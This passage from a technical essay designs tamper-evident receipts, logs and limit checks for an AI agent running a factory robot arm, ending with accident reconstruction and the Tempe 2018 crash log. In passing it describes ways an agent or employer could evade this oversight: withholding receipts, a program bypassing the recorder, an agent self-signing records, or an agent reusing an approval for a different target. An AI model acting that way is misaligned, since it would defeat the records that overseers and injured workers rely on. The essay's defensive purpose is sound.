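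The proof works like disclosing a single field from a state record. For a log with a year of the cell's records, it needs at most 19 hashes, or 608 bytes, and the verifier can check it offline.

Registration has several limits:

- **The issuer chooses what to register.** Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can submit only some of their statements, and advise against accepting a statement without a proof from a trusted log. That is good advice for a receipt the employer presents in its own defence. It does nothing about a receipt the employer never shows anyone.
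- **The operator can show different people different logs.** A single proof can't reveal this. Somebody has to fetch the log's signed state regularly, check that it extends the earlier one, and compare it with what others received. Toraman says that registering without monitoring gives "an auditable record and no equivocation defence", equivocation being the signing of two histories.
- **The operator may be the employer.** Wilder allows an issuer to run its own log if it discloses this, but verifiers must not treat such a registration as outside evidence.
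- **Entries are permanent.** Toraman requires the issuer to submit the whole receipt, including the agent's name and the times, and nobody can remove it later.

The SCITT specification allows an issuer to register a statement about a hash instead of the data. For the arm, I would register checkpoints rather than receipts, one every hour and one after each event. This keeps production data out of the log while making later changes to anything before the checkpoint detectable. An insurer or a trade union could monitor the log, since both would have a reason to check it.

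None of this works without modification yet. The software accompanying Toraman's draft omits header fields that SCITT requires, so a log can reject its receipts, and Wilder's prototype can't register receipts at all.

A factory could also use a private notary. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a scheme in which each device sends the hash and time of every log entry to a notary, which is a trusted party such as the manufacturer or a regulator. Once an hour, the notary arranges the hashes in a tree by time, publishes the root, and deletes the rest except for some compact check data. If somebody later alters the device's log, the check data narrows the change down to a span of less than a second in the log.

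Other machines can ask the notary for proof that an entry existed. If the arm takes parts from a conveyor, the conveyor's owner can keep proof that the arm logged the handover, even if the arm's log later disappears. Each submission also includes a chained hash that exposes changes to entries still waiting to be sent, so the scheme suits devices with poor connections. Its weakness is that everyone has to trust the notary.

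### Actions that never produced a receipt

*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) says that logs should be sound (what they record happened), complete (they record everything they should) and tamper-proof. Hash chains help only against tampering. If a program bypasses the recorder and commands a robot arm directly, the log will be missing that action, but its hash chain will still verify.

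A counter in the controller would reveal commands that have no receipts. The controller adds one to the count whenever it accepts a command, whatever the source, and the recorder copies the count into each outcome record. If receipt 318 has the count 41,208, for example, the next receipt should have 41,209. If it has 41,211 instead, the controller accepted two commands that have no receipts.

The arm's maker has to build this counter, keep it running through power cuts and provide no way to reset it. Moves made with the hand-held control need a separate count, or ordinary maintenance will look like concealment. After an accident, the investigator should read the counter from the controller itself, because a recorder that leaves out receipts could also report a false count. Even an accurate counter gives only the number of missing commands, not what they were. If a technician replaces the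 controller, the count restarts from zero, so the intervention log needs to include the old controller's final count.

Kacianka and colleagues suggest combining internal logs with outside observation, because outside observation can capture events that no designer foresaw. In their example, a cleaning robot is alone in a room with a vase, and the vase ends up broken. The robot's log shows a collision, but the robot may have hit a wall, the vase, or a cat that then knocked over the vase. In the work cell, the overhead camera could show the arm moving at a time for which no receipt exists, if the footage is still in the buffer.

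### Who holds the key

Sharif lets an agent write its own records at the lowest levels of trust, if it declares that it does so. Otherwise, Sharif recommends an independent recorder with its own key, reasoning that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That may be true if the worry is a misbehaving agent, but not if the employer runs the recorder.

| Where the key is | Who could sign a false record | What it is good for |
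|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | Anyone who controls that computer, possibly the agent | Finding accidental damage and later edits by outsiders |
| The controller | Anyone who can change the controller's software | Recording what the machine accepted and did, though not who approved it |
| A separate recorder | Whoever administers it | Keeping the agent away from the evidence |
| Secure hardware on site | Anyone who can feed it false data or break the chip | Keeping the key from the employer as well |

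For a cell with one agent and one employer, a separate recorder that sends checkpoints to the insurer is probably the best value. If the controller can also sign the outcome, its signature is worth adding because the recorder can't forge it.

Different keys don't prove different owners. Toraman distinguishes keys under the same administration, separate roles within one organisation, and independent organisations, and accepts only the last as independent evidence. None of the software covered by the draft can establish that two organisations are independent, so a lawyer would have to look at contracts and company records.

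### Wilder's three parties

Wilder's draft tries to ensure that no single party can forge or disown a receipt. The signing key is in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. Three parties share control:

- **The site owner** houses the computer and keeps it running. The owner can unplug it but can't extract the key or sign anything.
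- **The chip maker** vouches that the key is inside a genuine chip. The receipt also includes hashes of the software that started on it.
- **The issuer**, typically a witness service, writes the receipt, has the chip sign it, and registers it with a log. The issuer can't sign while the chip is off.

The issuer also posts the receipt to a system the site already uses, such as maintenance ticketing, and records a hash of the reply. If an outside company runs that system, its copy makes the record even harder to falsify later.

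According to the draft, a receipt shows that "a specific engagement occurred at a specific site under a specific envelope". I think "occurred" is too strong. Wilder states elsewhere that a receipt doesn't establish that site conditions were as recorded, and that a compromised chip can sign receipts for work that never took place. The chip protects the key, but the scanner's cable runs through the employer's building, where the employer could tamper with it. The chip also spends years in the hands of a party that may want to compromise it, and the draft leaves it to the chip maker to detect a compromised chip.

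The design also assumes that the parties don't collude. The receipt must record whether the issuer and the site owner are affiliated, independent, or unwilling to disclose it, and a verifier must not treat nondisclosure as independence. But the issuer reports this itself, and "independent" means only that neither party controls the other and that they have no common owner. A witness service that gets most of its income from the employer would qualify. The draft is also inconsistent, because "affiliated" covers the case where the issuer and site owner are the same party, which its trust model forbids.

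In the weaker "delegated" mode, the issuer signs with its own key, which may be on a server anywhere, and the chip only supplies a credential authorising the signature. The promise that nobody can extract the signing key no longer holds, so a thief or a dishonest employee might copy it. The verifier must check the issuer's manifest, a separate document, to find out which mode applies, so a lawyer who has only the receipt should assume the weaker one.

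Disputes over stolen keys are also unresolved. Either the site owner or the issuer may announce that a key must not sign any more receipts, but only the issuer may announce that earlier receipts are unreliable. An issuer could use this to disown an awkward receipt after an accident. To limit this, Wilder requires verifiers to report the announcement but not to discard the receipt on that basis alone. Verifiers must also use the log's records, not the signer's timestamps, to determine whether the receipt or the announcement came first, but the draft doesn't yet define how a log should supply the time.

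One receipt covers a whole period of work, such as the half-hour patrol in the draft's example, and includes the issuer's verdict on whether the work stayed within its limits. The arm would still need a receipt for each move. The draft applies only to chips that stay at the site, so it suits a fixed arm but not yet a robot that carries the chip.

### What sealing costs

Creating and saving records takes little computing time. Son measured 0.73 µs to add a hash-chained record in memory and reports that saving one permanently takes about 1 ms. Son's system avoids that delay by keeping about 30,000 records in memory and saving them later, so a power cut could destroy the records an investigator wants.

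That risk is unnecessary, because saving three records per move takes about 3 ms, or about 1.2 s over a shift of 400 moves. Only the first two records have to be safely stored before the arm starts.

A receipt with full hashes and all three sensor references takes between 5 and 6 KB, so a year's 100,000 moves take less than 600 MB. The sensor data takes more than 2,000 times as much space. In Koisser and Sadeghi's tests, the notary had to store about 8 KB per device for each hour, or 16 MB for a year of eight-hour shifts. One server could process around 700,000 log entries a second, enough for millions of cells like this one.

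The factory can send checkpoints to an outside party while the arm works, so they don't delay it. But proving that the intent record existed *before* the arm moved requires the arm to wait until the record's hash has reached that party. That delay is hard to justify for routine moves, though it wouldn't be noticeable for a move that already needs a person's approval.

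## Judging whether the action stayed within its limits

The seal on receipt 318 lets an investigator check that nobody has edited it. After an accident, though, people are more likely to argue about whether the arm stayed below 0.25 m/s and 50 N and out of the zone where people stand. To settle that, the investigator needs sensor readings, a calculation of what the arm could have done between readings, and a rule for readings close to a limit.

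### Approval, report and effect

The three claims that Toraman separates, about the approval, the controller's report and the observed effect, can each fail alone:

- The shift leader approves a move to tray A, but the agent uses the approval to send the part to tray B. The controller correctly reports success, and a scale under tray B registers the part.
- The shift leader approves the move and the part arrives, but a fault makes the controller report "failed".
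- The shift leader approves the move and the controller reports "succeeded", but the part is on the floor.

The receipt can be valid in all three cases, so Toraman forbids issuers from presenting it as evidence of any of these claims. Separate records of the approval, the report and the observation may share a hash of the action, but the shared hash shows only that the records concern the same action.

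A verifier must report separately whether the receipt is intact and whether it answers the question asked. If an insurer wants proof of delivery and a valid receipt doesn't provide it, the verifier should report that the receipt is insufficient for that purpose, not invalid. Even with a signed observation from the scale, the verifier may report only that delivery is proven under a stated policy, which names the witnesses it trusts. If the controller reports success and the scale shows no part, Toraman wants the verifier to report the conflict and keep both statements.

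Toraman's draft doesn't define a format for the controller's statement or the witness's. *Outcome Binding for Authorized Actions and Independently Observed Effects* (Schrock, 2026), another individual IETF draft, which expires on 29 January 2027, proposes one. The authorization lists each predicted effect and the kind of source that must confirm it. In Schrock's example, an industrial plant takes part in a scheme to relieve the electricity grid. The plant's controller must confirm that it dispatched the command, and an independent meter must show at least 5 MW delivered.

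If the meter shows 5.2 MW over the agreed five minutes, the result is "in bounds". If it shows 4.8 MW, the result is "divergent" and nobody should pay, even though the controller did everything asked of it. If the meter's statement is missing, the state is "indeterminate", and the software must not simply resend the command. Schrock has tested this payment process only in simulation.

None of Toraman's three claims is about limits. Someone could approve a move, the controller could report it correctly and the part could be delivered, even if the move passed through the zone. Schrock's format could cover this if the authorization also included a prediction that peak force would be at most 50 N and the name of the sensor that had to confirm it.

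### When evidence is missing

Suppose the lawyer asks whether the arm pressed on anything with more than 50 N, and the employer hands over no force readings. Toraman requires verifiers to distinguish four results that people easily confuse:

| Result | Meaning | Example for the arm's force limit |
|---|---|---|
| `NOT_CLAIMED` | The issuer made no claim on this point | The receipt has no force value and refers to no force file |
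| `NOT_PROVIDED` | A claim may exist, but the verifier has no acceptable evidence of it | The receipt refers to a force file that nobody has handed over |
| `NOT_APPLICABLE` | The question doesn't arise | The agent only read a temperature |
| `INDETERMINATE` | The evidence doesn't settle the question | The reading is too close to 50 N |

None of these shows whether the arm stayed within the limit. Toraman also requires a finding to be about the object that failed. If the force file no longer matches its hash, the finding is that the file has changed, and the verifier can't conclude from this that the arm pressed too hard.

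A default value causes similar confusion. Toraman rejected a proposal to add a field for physical completion with "none" as its default, partly because readers couldn't tell whether an issuer had considered the question or had never heard of it. A conformance field that defaults to "within" would be worse, because the receipt would show that the action stayed within its limits even if nobody had checked.

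*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), an individual IETF draft that expires on 8 March 2027, covers commands that stop or restrict an agent. If the acknowledgement of a stop command is missing, the command may never have arrived or may have arrived late, the recorder may have failed, two clocks may be out of sync, the record may have been deleted when its retention period ended, or somebody may be suppressing it. Withheld receipts leave the same kind of gap in the record.

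Abak distinguishes a missing record from a negative observation, which is a record that something did not happen within stated bounds. "No contact" is too vague to count, but "The wrist sensor registered no force above 50 N from 14:03:11.262 to 14:03:16.420" does count because it specifies the quantity, the place and the period. That observation doesn't rule out a blow from the arm's elbow, which the wrist sensor can't detect.

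### Where the arm could have gone between readings

Suppose the only position data are the pre-state and the post-state, recorded 4 s apart. In the post-state, the tool point (the centre of the gripper) is 0.6 m from where it started. If the arm never exceeded 0.25 m/s, the tool point travelled at most 1 m.

To picture where it could have gone, pin the ends of a 1 m string to those two places and pull the string tight with a pencil. The pencil traces an ellipse, and the tool point can't have left it. The ellipse is widest in the middle, where it extends sideways by half its shorter axis:

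√(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4 m

The zone begins 0.3 m from the straight line, so these two readings can't rule out entry. The calculation should also use the time between the readings, not the 4 s the agent requested. That time is 4.13 s, measured from the oldest reading in the pre-state to the first post-state, which raises the possible deviation from the line to 0.42 m.

More readings shrink the ellipse quickly. For two readings a distance *d* apart, taken *t* seconds apart, with a speed cap *v*, the farthest sideways excursion is

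½ √((*vt*)² − *d*²)

The table assumes that the readings are evenly spaced along the straight line, so *d* is 0.15 m for every second between them.

| Time between readings | Farthest possible excursion | Could the tool point have reached the zone? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.4 m | Yes |
| 2 s | 0.2 m | No |
| 0.1 s | 10 mm | No |
| 1 ms | 0.1 mm | No |

One extra reading halfway through the move is enough in theory, but it leaves a margin of only 10 cm for all other errors. With readings every 0.1 s, the bound is 10 mm in the middle of the move and rises to 12.5 mm near the start and end, where the arm is slow and neighbouring readings nearly coincide.

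The calculation depends on several conditions:

- Something other than the agent enforced the speed cap. The argument assumes that the arm kept one limit in order to show that it kept another. If a technician had raised the cap to 0.35 m/s, the bound from two readings would be 63 cm, and the bound from readings every 0.1 s would be 16 mm.
- The clocks and positions are accurate. If the real interval were 110 ms instead of 100 ms, the 10 mm would become 11.5 mm. Any error in the position readings comes on top.
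- The readings are genuine, since somebody who can falsify sensor data can draw any path.
- The result covers only the tool point. The elbow can swing out while the tool point barely moves, and a long part sticks out of the gripper. An investigator has to calculate the positions of both from the joint angles and the arm's dimensions, and needs a speed bound for each.

Frequent readings make the first condition much less important. To reach the zone and return between two readings 0.1 s apart, the tool point would have to move at about 6 m/s. If the motors can't drive the arm that fast, the tool point can't have entered the zone between readings, whatever the speed setting was.

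If acceleration is also limited, a sparse record can be enough to show that the arm stayed out of the zone. Suppose the controller limits acceleration to 0.25 m/s², so the arm takes 1 s to reach full speed and 1 s to stop, and the arm was at rest at both readings. It can then travel at most 0.75 m in 4 s. The ellipse extends only 22.5 cm sideways, so the arm cannot have reached the zone between the two readings.

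### The general form of the argument

In *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, Fainekos and Pappas use the same reasoning to test rules about continuous movement from samples alone. MITL is a formal language for rules that involve time, such as "stop within half a second". If the movement meets certain restrictions and the samples satisfy the rule robustly, meaning with some margin, the continuous movement should satisfy the rule too.

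The speed cap means the arm could have strayed at most 10 mm from its sampled path between samples. That path stayed 300 mm from the zone, so the arm cannot have entered it. If the path had run 8 mm from the zone, every sample would still have satisfied the rule, but the arm could have entered the zone between samples. A record should therefore include the margin, here the distance to the zone, as well as the verdict. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, by Fainekos and Pappas, likewise replaces a yes-or-no answer with a scale of values.

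Some rules are harder to check from samples than others. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) examines how far samples capture a rule's meaning, and its main results apply to rules that don't put one time condition inside another, such as "Never enter the zone." The rule "Whenever a person comes within 0.5 m, stop within half a second" does, because it contains a deadline that starts at an unpredictable moment, and the samples might miss that moment.

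Or describes a cautious check that authorizes an action only if every limit holds in the worst state that the uncertain evidence allows. An investigator can apply the same idea after the action by considering every movement that fits the readings. If all of them stay within the limit, the arm did too, and if all of them exceed it, so did the arm. If only some exceed it, the question is undecided.

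### Speed and force between readings

Position readings, like the log line, give only average speeds, so they can prove a breach of the speed limit more easily than compliance with it. An average of 0.30 m/s over 0.1 s shows that the arm broke the limit, but an arm that averaged 0.24 m/s might still have reached 0.28 m/s for part of that time.

Reading the position more often helps only up to a point. At the speed limit, the arm moves just 0.25 mm in 1 ms, so an error of 0.02 mm at each end can change the calculated speed by 0.04 m/s. Calculating over a longer interval reduces this error but gives the arm more time to speed up and slow down unseen. If each position has an error of at most *e* and the arm can't accelerate by more than *A*, the true speed can exceed the calculated speed by at most

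2*e*/*t* + *At*/2

Suppose the motors can accelerate the arm at up to 2 m/s². The best interval is then about 6 ms, and the true speed can exceed the calculated speed by at most 0.013 m/s. A calculated top speed of 0.237 m/s or less would show that the arm stayed within the limit.

Force limits are even harder to check than position limits, because a force can go from zero to 50 N in a few milliseconds, while an arm can't move 30 cm between two readings. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s into something that pushes back with 75 N for every millimetre it is compressed, the force rises by about 19 N per millisecond.

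If the software reads the force sensor ten times a second, it catches a 10 ms contact only about one time in ten, and even then it will probably miss the peak. If the force rises and falls smoothly and peaks at 60 N, it exceeds the 50 N limit for only 37% of the contact, so the record would show the breach about 4% of the time.

The sensor therefore has to keep a peak-hold value, the highest force since the last reset. Electronics next to the sensor update this value much faster than the software reads it. The software resets it before the move, reads it afterwards and records the times of the reset and the reading, because otherwise the peak might belong to an earlier move.

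The electronics must also find the peak before any smoothing. A common filter with a time constant of 20 ms would reduce a steady 60 N push lasting 10 ms to a reading of 24 N. Without smoothing, however, the peak includes noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 N, the highest of 4,000 readings during a steady 47 N push will typically be almost 51 N. The calibration should therefore test the peak-hold value itself, using short pushes of known force.

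### Readings close to the limit

Suppose the peak-hold value for the 14:03 move is 48 N, with an uncertainty of 3 N. By the usual convention, this means the true peak has about a 95% probability of being between 45 and 51 N. The limit is 50 N, so the reading does not establish whether the move stayed within it.

Specialists in measurement have worked out how to handle such cases. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), guidance that several international standards bodies produced jointly, illustrates an interval that straddles a limit and labels it "Conformity cannot be decided". If the possible values follow a bell curve and little else is known about the force, it is possible to go further and calculate the probability that the arm kept the limit:

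Φ((limit − reading) / *u*) = Φ((50 − 48) / 1.5) ≈ 91%

Here *u* is the standard uncertainty, half of the 3 N, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The arm probably stayed within the limit, but there is a 9% chance that it didn't.

Whether 91% is good enough is a matter of policy, and a decision rule settles it. Depending on the rule, the same reading can pass, fail or remain open:

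| Rule | Counts as within the limit | Verdict on 48 N |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | Readings up to 50 N | Within |
| Guarded acceptance | Readings up to 47 N | Not within |
| Guarded rejection | Readings up to 53 N | Within |
| Three outcomes | Up to 47 N; from 53 N the arm exceeded the limit | Undecided |

Simple acceptance can be wrong half the time for readings right at the limit. Guarded acceptance subtracts the uncertainty from the limit first, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing a move to 2.3% at most. Guarded rejection suits cases that require clear evidence before anyone is penalised. OIML's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit, the police should issue a ticket only from about 107 km/h. Showing with the same certainty that the arm exceeded its limit would require a reading of 54.6 N.

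An employer would prefer guarded rejection, and an injured worker's lawyer would prefer guarded acceptance. The operating envelope should therefore specify the decision rule in advance, just as the mirror laboratory fixed its pass criterion before any deposition. The three-outcome rule is best for an investigation because it makes any doubt visible to the court or insurer that has to deal with it.

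Guard bands increase false rejections. In an OIML example, a factory tests 100 resistors, 10 of them faulty, and uses a narrow guard band. The share of accepted resistors that are faulty falls to about 1%, but 7 of the 16 rejected resistors are good. Similarly, an employer who stopped the cell after every reading above 47 N would stop it for many harmless moves.

*Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from UKAS, the body that accredits British laboratories, calls a conformity decision "worthless" if nobody considers measurement uncertainty at any stage. Under one of its sample rules, a pressure up to 120 kPa passes, a pressure above 130 kPa fails, and anything in between requires a retest. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022) also bases the decision on both the measurement and its uncertainty.

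A technician can recalibrate the sensor after an accident, even though the accident itself can't be measured again. If a more careful calibration cut the uncertainty to 1.5 N, the true peak would lie between 46.5 and 49.5 N, within the limit. If the calibration showed that the sensor had been reading 8 N too low, the corrected peak would be 56 N, a breach under every rule in the table.

Schrock's comparisons don't account for measurement uncertainty, so a reading of 48 N passes a prediction of "at most 50 N". A designer who uses that format should enter 47 N as the limit to build the guard band into the prediction.

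### A verdict inside the receipt

Wilder's draft includes a field for the verdict, `envelopeConformance`, with five permitted values:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `WITHIN` | The work stayed within the envelope |
| `EXCEEDED_TEMPORAL` | It broke the limits on time |
| `EXCEEDED_GEO` | It broke the limits on place |
| `EXCEEDED_ACTOR` | It broke the limits on who or what may do the work |
| `UNKNOWN` | The issuer doesn't know |

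The issuer may claim `WITHIN` only after checking the work against the envelope whose hash is in the receipt. This is a good rule because it stops software from writing `WITHIN` by default.

The field has no value for excessive force or speed. Wilder defines the envelope as the permitted actors and types of work, the place, the time, and any site rules it refers to. The site rules could therefore include a 50 N force limit, but an issuer who knew that the arm had pressed with 60 N would have no accurate value to enter. `WITHIN` and `UNKNOWN` would both be false, and the other three values are for other limits. The field also has no value for a forbidden type of work, although the envelope covers types of work.

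The field also holds only one value, so it can't record that a robot both left its area and stayed too late. If a receipt covered half an hour, in which the arm makes about 25 moves, the verdict would not identify which moves broke a limit.

`UNKNOWN` could mean that nobody checked, that data were missing, or that a reading was too close to the limit to judge. An investigator would respond differently to each. The field doesn't show how the issuer reached its verdict, how often a sensor took readings, or how accurate those readings were. The receipt contains only hashes of the envelope and the detailed evidence, so an outsider can confirm that the issuer claimed `WITHIN` but can't repeat the check without the original documents.

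For the arm, it would be better to record one result for each limit, with the measured value, its uncertainty, the decision rule and the reason. These results belong in a separate signed record that refers to the receipt, because a later calibration may change them. UKAS points out that a laboratory doesn't have to give a verdict unless the customer asks for one. It can report the measurement beside the limit and let the customer decide. Outsiders may prefer that arrangement if an employer has an interest in the verdict.

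### When the limits were wrong

A robot arm can stay within every limit and still break someone's wrist, because the people who set the limits sometimes choose badly. Wilder's draft forbids anyone to infer from a receipt that the action was safe.

The edge of the zone may well be too close to the arm's path. It is 0.3 m away, so a person who steps out of the zone at 1.5 m/s reaches the path in 0.2 s. If the scanner and brakes need 0.5 s to stop the arm, it will still be moving when the person gets there. The records would still correctly show that the arm never entered the zone.

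A force limit can be wrong for a particular part. Pressing with 50 N through a 1 cm² pad may only leave a bruise, but through a metal edge with a tenth of that area, the pressure is ten times as high and may cut. If somebody set the limit for padded grippers and the cell later started handling sheet metal, the envelope would still contain the 50 N limit and its hash would still be valid.

Limits can also become wrong without anyone changing them. Or's warehouse robot, which travels at 1.2 m/s, needs 0.95 m to stop if its brakes can slow it by 1.6 m/s². The distance is the sum of what it covers before it reacts, what it covers while braking, and a margin:

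1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

If worn brakes provide only 1.0 m/s² of deceleration, the stopping distance grows to 1.22 m, so a rule requiring 1 m of clear space is no longer adequate, though it was when the brakes were new.

In Or's definition, a silent failure occurs when software authorizes an action that is unsafe in the true state of the world, or authorizes one without sufficient evidence. An action can therefore be a failure even if nobody gets hurt. This helps in judging limits because an employer can look for actions the software should not have allowed instead of waiting for an injury.

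To judge whether the limits were right, an investigator needs evidence from outside the receipt, such as the risk assessment, stopping-time tests, maintenance records and earlier near misses. The receipt identifies the version of the envelope and the risk assessment behind it, so the investigator can ask who chose 0.3 m, what stopping time they assumed, and whether anyone has measured it since.

### A checklist for each limit

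An investigator can work through the following steps for each limit in the envelope:

1. Find the envelope document that matches the hash in the receipt, and confirm that the controller was using those limits. If this isn't possible, the result is undecided, with the reason "limits unknown".
2. Collect the readings that bear on the limit, and check their hashes, their calibration and whether they cover the whole move. Note any gaps.
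3. Correct the readings for known errors, such as a sensor that reads too low.
4. Look for a clear breach. If a reading is over the limit by more than its uncertainty, the result is exceeded, and gaps elsewhere in the data can't change that.
5. If there is no clear breach but readings are missing, the result is undecided unless other data can bridge the gap. Give the reason as "not claimed" or "not provided".
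6. Work out the worst that could have happened between the readings. Write down the assumptions about speed or acceleration, and who enforced them. If nothing limits what could have happened, the result is undecided, with the reason "gap between readings".
7. Add the measurement uncertainty to that worst case. If the total still meets the limit, the result is within. If not, it is undecided, with the reason "too close to the limit".
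8. Check whether the result relies on another limit. If the zone result assumes the speed cap and the speed result is undecided, recalculate with the fastest speed the motors can reach.

An investigator can combine the results using an order of precedence like Schrock's. If the move exceeded any limit, it exceeded its envelope. If it exceeded none but at least one result is undecided, the whole move is undecided. The move was within its envelope only if it was within every limit.

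Suppose that no part of the arm or its load came closer to the zone than 210 mm, that the calculated top speed was 0.19 m/s, and that the peak force was the 48 N discussed above. The signed record of the check would then contain the following:

```
{
  "record": "limit_check",
  "receipt_id": "cell4-000318",
  "envelope": {"id": "cell4-shared-space", "version": 12, "hash": "sha256:c3d8..."},
  "decision_rule": "three outcomes, 95% interval",
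  "checks": [
    {"limit": "stay out of zone", "closest_mm": 210, "uncertainty_mm": 5,
      "result": "within", "assumes": "top speed of the motors"},
    {"limit": "speed at most 250 mm/s", "highest_mm_s": 190, "uncertainty_mm_s": 13,
      "result": "within", "assumes": "acceleration at most 2 m/s2"},
    {"limit": "force at most 50 N", "highest_n": 48, "uncertainty_n": 3,
      "result": "undecided", "reason": "too close to the limit"},
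    {"limit": "permitted tools and hours",
      "result": "within"}
  ],
  "overall": "undecided",
  "basis_of_limits": "RA-cell4-07"
}
```

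## Reconstructing an accident from the records

A limit check covers one move, but an investigator looking into a worker's broken wrist may not know which move caused it. Receipt 318 reports that the arm delivered its part at 14:03:15. The arm moved again about 24 seconds later. Suppose the file that the employer hands over ends with receipt 318, so everyone assumes that the delivery caused the injury.

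Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, divide an investigation into gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and, if necessary, making changes. For a machine with signed receipts, the work before any changes comes down to seven steps:

1. Preserve the machine and the data.
2. Put all the records on a common timeline.
3. Verify the receipts and look for missing ones.
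4. Compare the command, the reported outcome and the observed outcome.
5. Find the first point where events departed from what should have happened.
6. Test the possible causes.
7. State what remains unknown.

### Securing the evidence

Once the worker is safe, nobody should restart the controller or move the arm with the hand-held control. A restart can erase temporary memory, and moving the arm destroys the evidence of where it stopped. The investigator photographs the scene, reads the controller's log, alarms and command counter, and notes which software and limits are installed.

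The joint, scanner and camera data should be copied next, before new data overwrites them. The investigator hashes each copy and records who made it and when. The gripper and the worn brake are evidence too, so the employer shouldn't repair them yet. If a vendor hosts the model, the employer should ask the vendor at once to keep its logs.

### Building the timeline

Each device's times need correcting to one reference clock. The overhead camera stamps each image 38 ms after capturing it. If the first image that shows the gripper touching the worker's hand is stamped 14:03:40.438, the camera captured it at 14:03:40.400. The previous image, captured 100 ms earlier, still shows a gap, so contact began between 14:03:40.300 and 14:03:40.400. An event that two devices recorded, such as the arm starting to move, is a good check on these corrections.

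| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:15.3 | Controller reports that the delivery succeeded | Receipt 318 |
| 14:03:16.4 | Arm is at rest | Receipt 318 |
| 14:03:37.5 | Worker steps into the zone | Scanner |
| 14:03:38.9 | Arm starts to move again | Joint data and video, but no receipt |
| 14:03:40.1 | Worker's hand leaves the zone towards the arm, and the controller begins a protective stop | Scanner and controller's log |
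| 14:03:40.3 to 14:03:40.4 | Gripper hits the hand | Video |
| 14:03:40.7 | Arm is at rest again | Joint data |

### Finding the missing receipt

Every signature and link in the employer's file is correct, up to record 951, the outcome of the 14:03:11 move. Evidence from outside the file shows that something is missing:

- The controller has counted 41,209 commands, one more than in receipt 318.
- The insurer has a checkpoint for record 954, which the recorder sent after the protective stop. The three missing records are the number that one completed move produces.
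- The controller's log has the identifier `cell4-000319` beside the command. The command therefore appears to have come through the software that writes receipts, and not from the hand-held control.

The checkpoint for record 954 shows that the missing records existed, so the employer has to explain where they went. A failed disk or a restore from an old backup could have caused the loss. If the employer later finds the records, the hash of record 954 must match the checkpoint. If the checkpoint had been for record 951, the more likely explanation would have been a program that bypassed the recorder.

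The missing outcome record also contained the hashes of the joint, scanner and camera files, so the investigator can't confirm that these files are unchanged. The investigator has to check them against each other instead, for example by testing whether the recorded joint angles match the gripper's position in each image.

### Comparing the records and finding the first divergence

| | 14:03:11 move | 14:03:38 move |
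|---|---|---|
| Command | Carry the part to the tray (receipt 318) | Return to the starting position (controller's log) |
| Reported outcome | "Succeeded" | "Protective stop" |
| Observed outcome | Part on the tray, nobody near the arm (video) | Gripper hits the worker's hand (video) |

The controller's reports match the video for both moves, so a false report isn't the problem. The investigator then goes through the later move chronologically to find the earliest event that should not have happened. That event is the start of the move at 14:03:38.9, when the worker had already been in the zone for 1.4 s. The software was supposed to check that the zone was clear before it sent the command.

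An investigator working backwards from the injury would have looked at the brake first, because the arm took 0.6 s to stop and a new brake would have stopped it in 0.5 s.

### Testing the causes

Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a graph of events and their causes. The graph can include things that should have happened but didn't, such as an alarm that never sounded. To test each link, investigators ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

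If the software had refused the command, the arm would have stayed still, so the failure to refuse was a cause of the contact. The worn brake did not cause the contact, because the gripper hit the hand 0.2 to 0.3 s after the stop began, when an arm with a new brake would also have been moving. The worn brake may still have made the injury worse by prolonging the push.

The worker's reach towards the arm and the agent's request to return to the starting position also pass the test. A cause in this sense is not necessarily a fault. The investigator still has to judge which causes somebody could reasonably have prevented, and the test doesn't help with that.

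The method also helps separate accidents that people have treated as one. In an invented case that Winfield and colleagues work through, an elderly woman falls from a chair and her care robot doesn't call for help. Their graph shows the fall and the failure to call for help as two accidents. The robot played no part in the fall, but all its ways of raising the alarm failed, largely because it had lost its connection to the home's sensors.

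### What the missing receipt would have shown

The scanner data shows that the zone was occupied, but not whether the software had it recorded as occupied when it sent the command. There are at least three possible explanations. The software may have used an old reading that showed the zone as clear, it may have had the zone recorded as occupied and followed a badly written rule, or somebody may have approved the move despite a warning. Receipt 319 would have contained the pre-state, the rule and any approval, which would probably have been enough to identify the right explanation.

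Each explanation calls for a different repair and points to different people. The investigator's report should list the three explanations, name the records that could decide between them, and explain why each record is unavailable. The operator's device may still be worth checking for a copy of the approval, as may the vendor's log for the tool's response.

### Tempe, 2018

Official investigations of self-driving car crashes show how detailed such a reconstruction can be. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash largely from the software's log. The table gives the main entries from the NTSB's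 *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted to km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
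| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | None | Operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and usually treated her as a new, stationary object.

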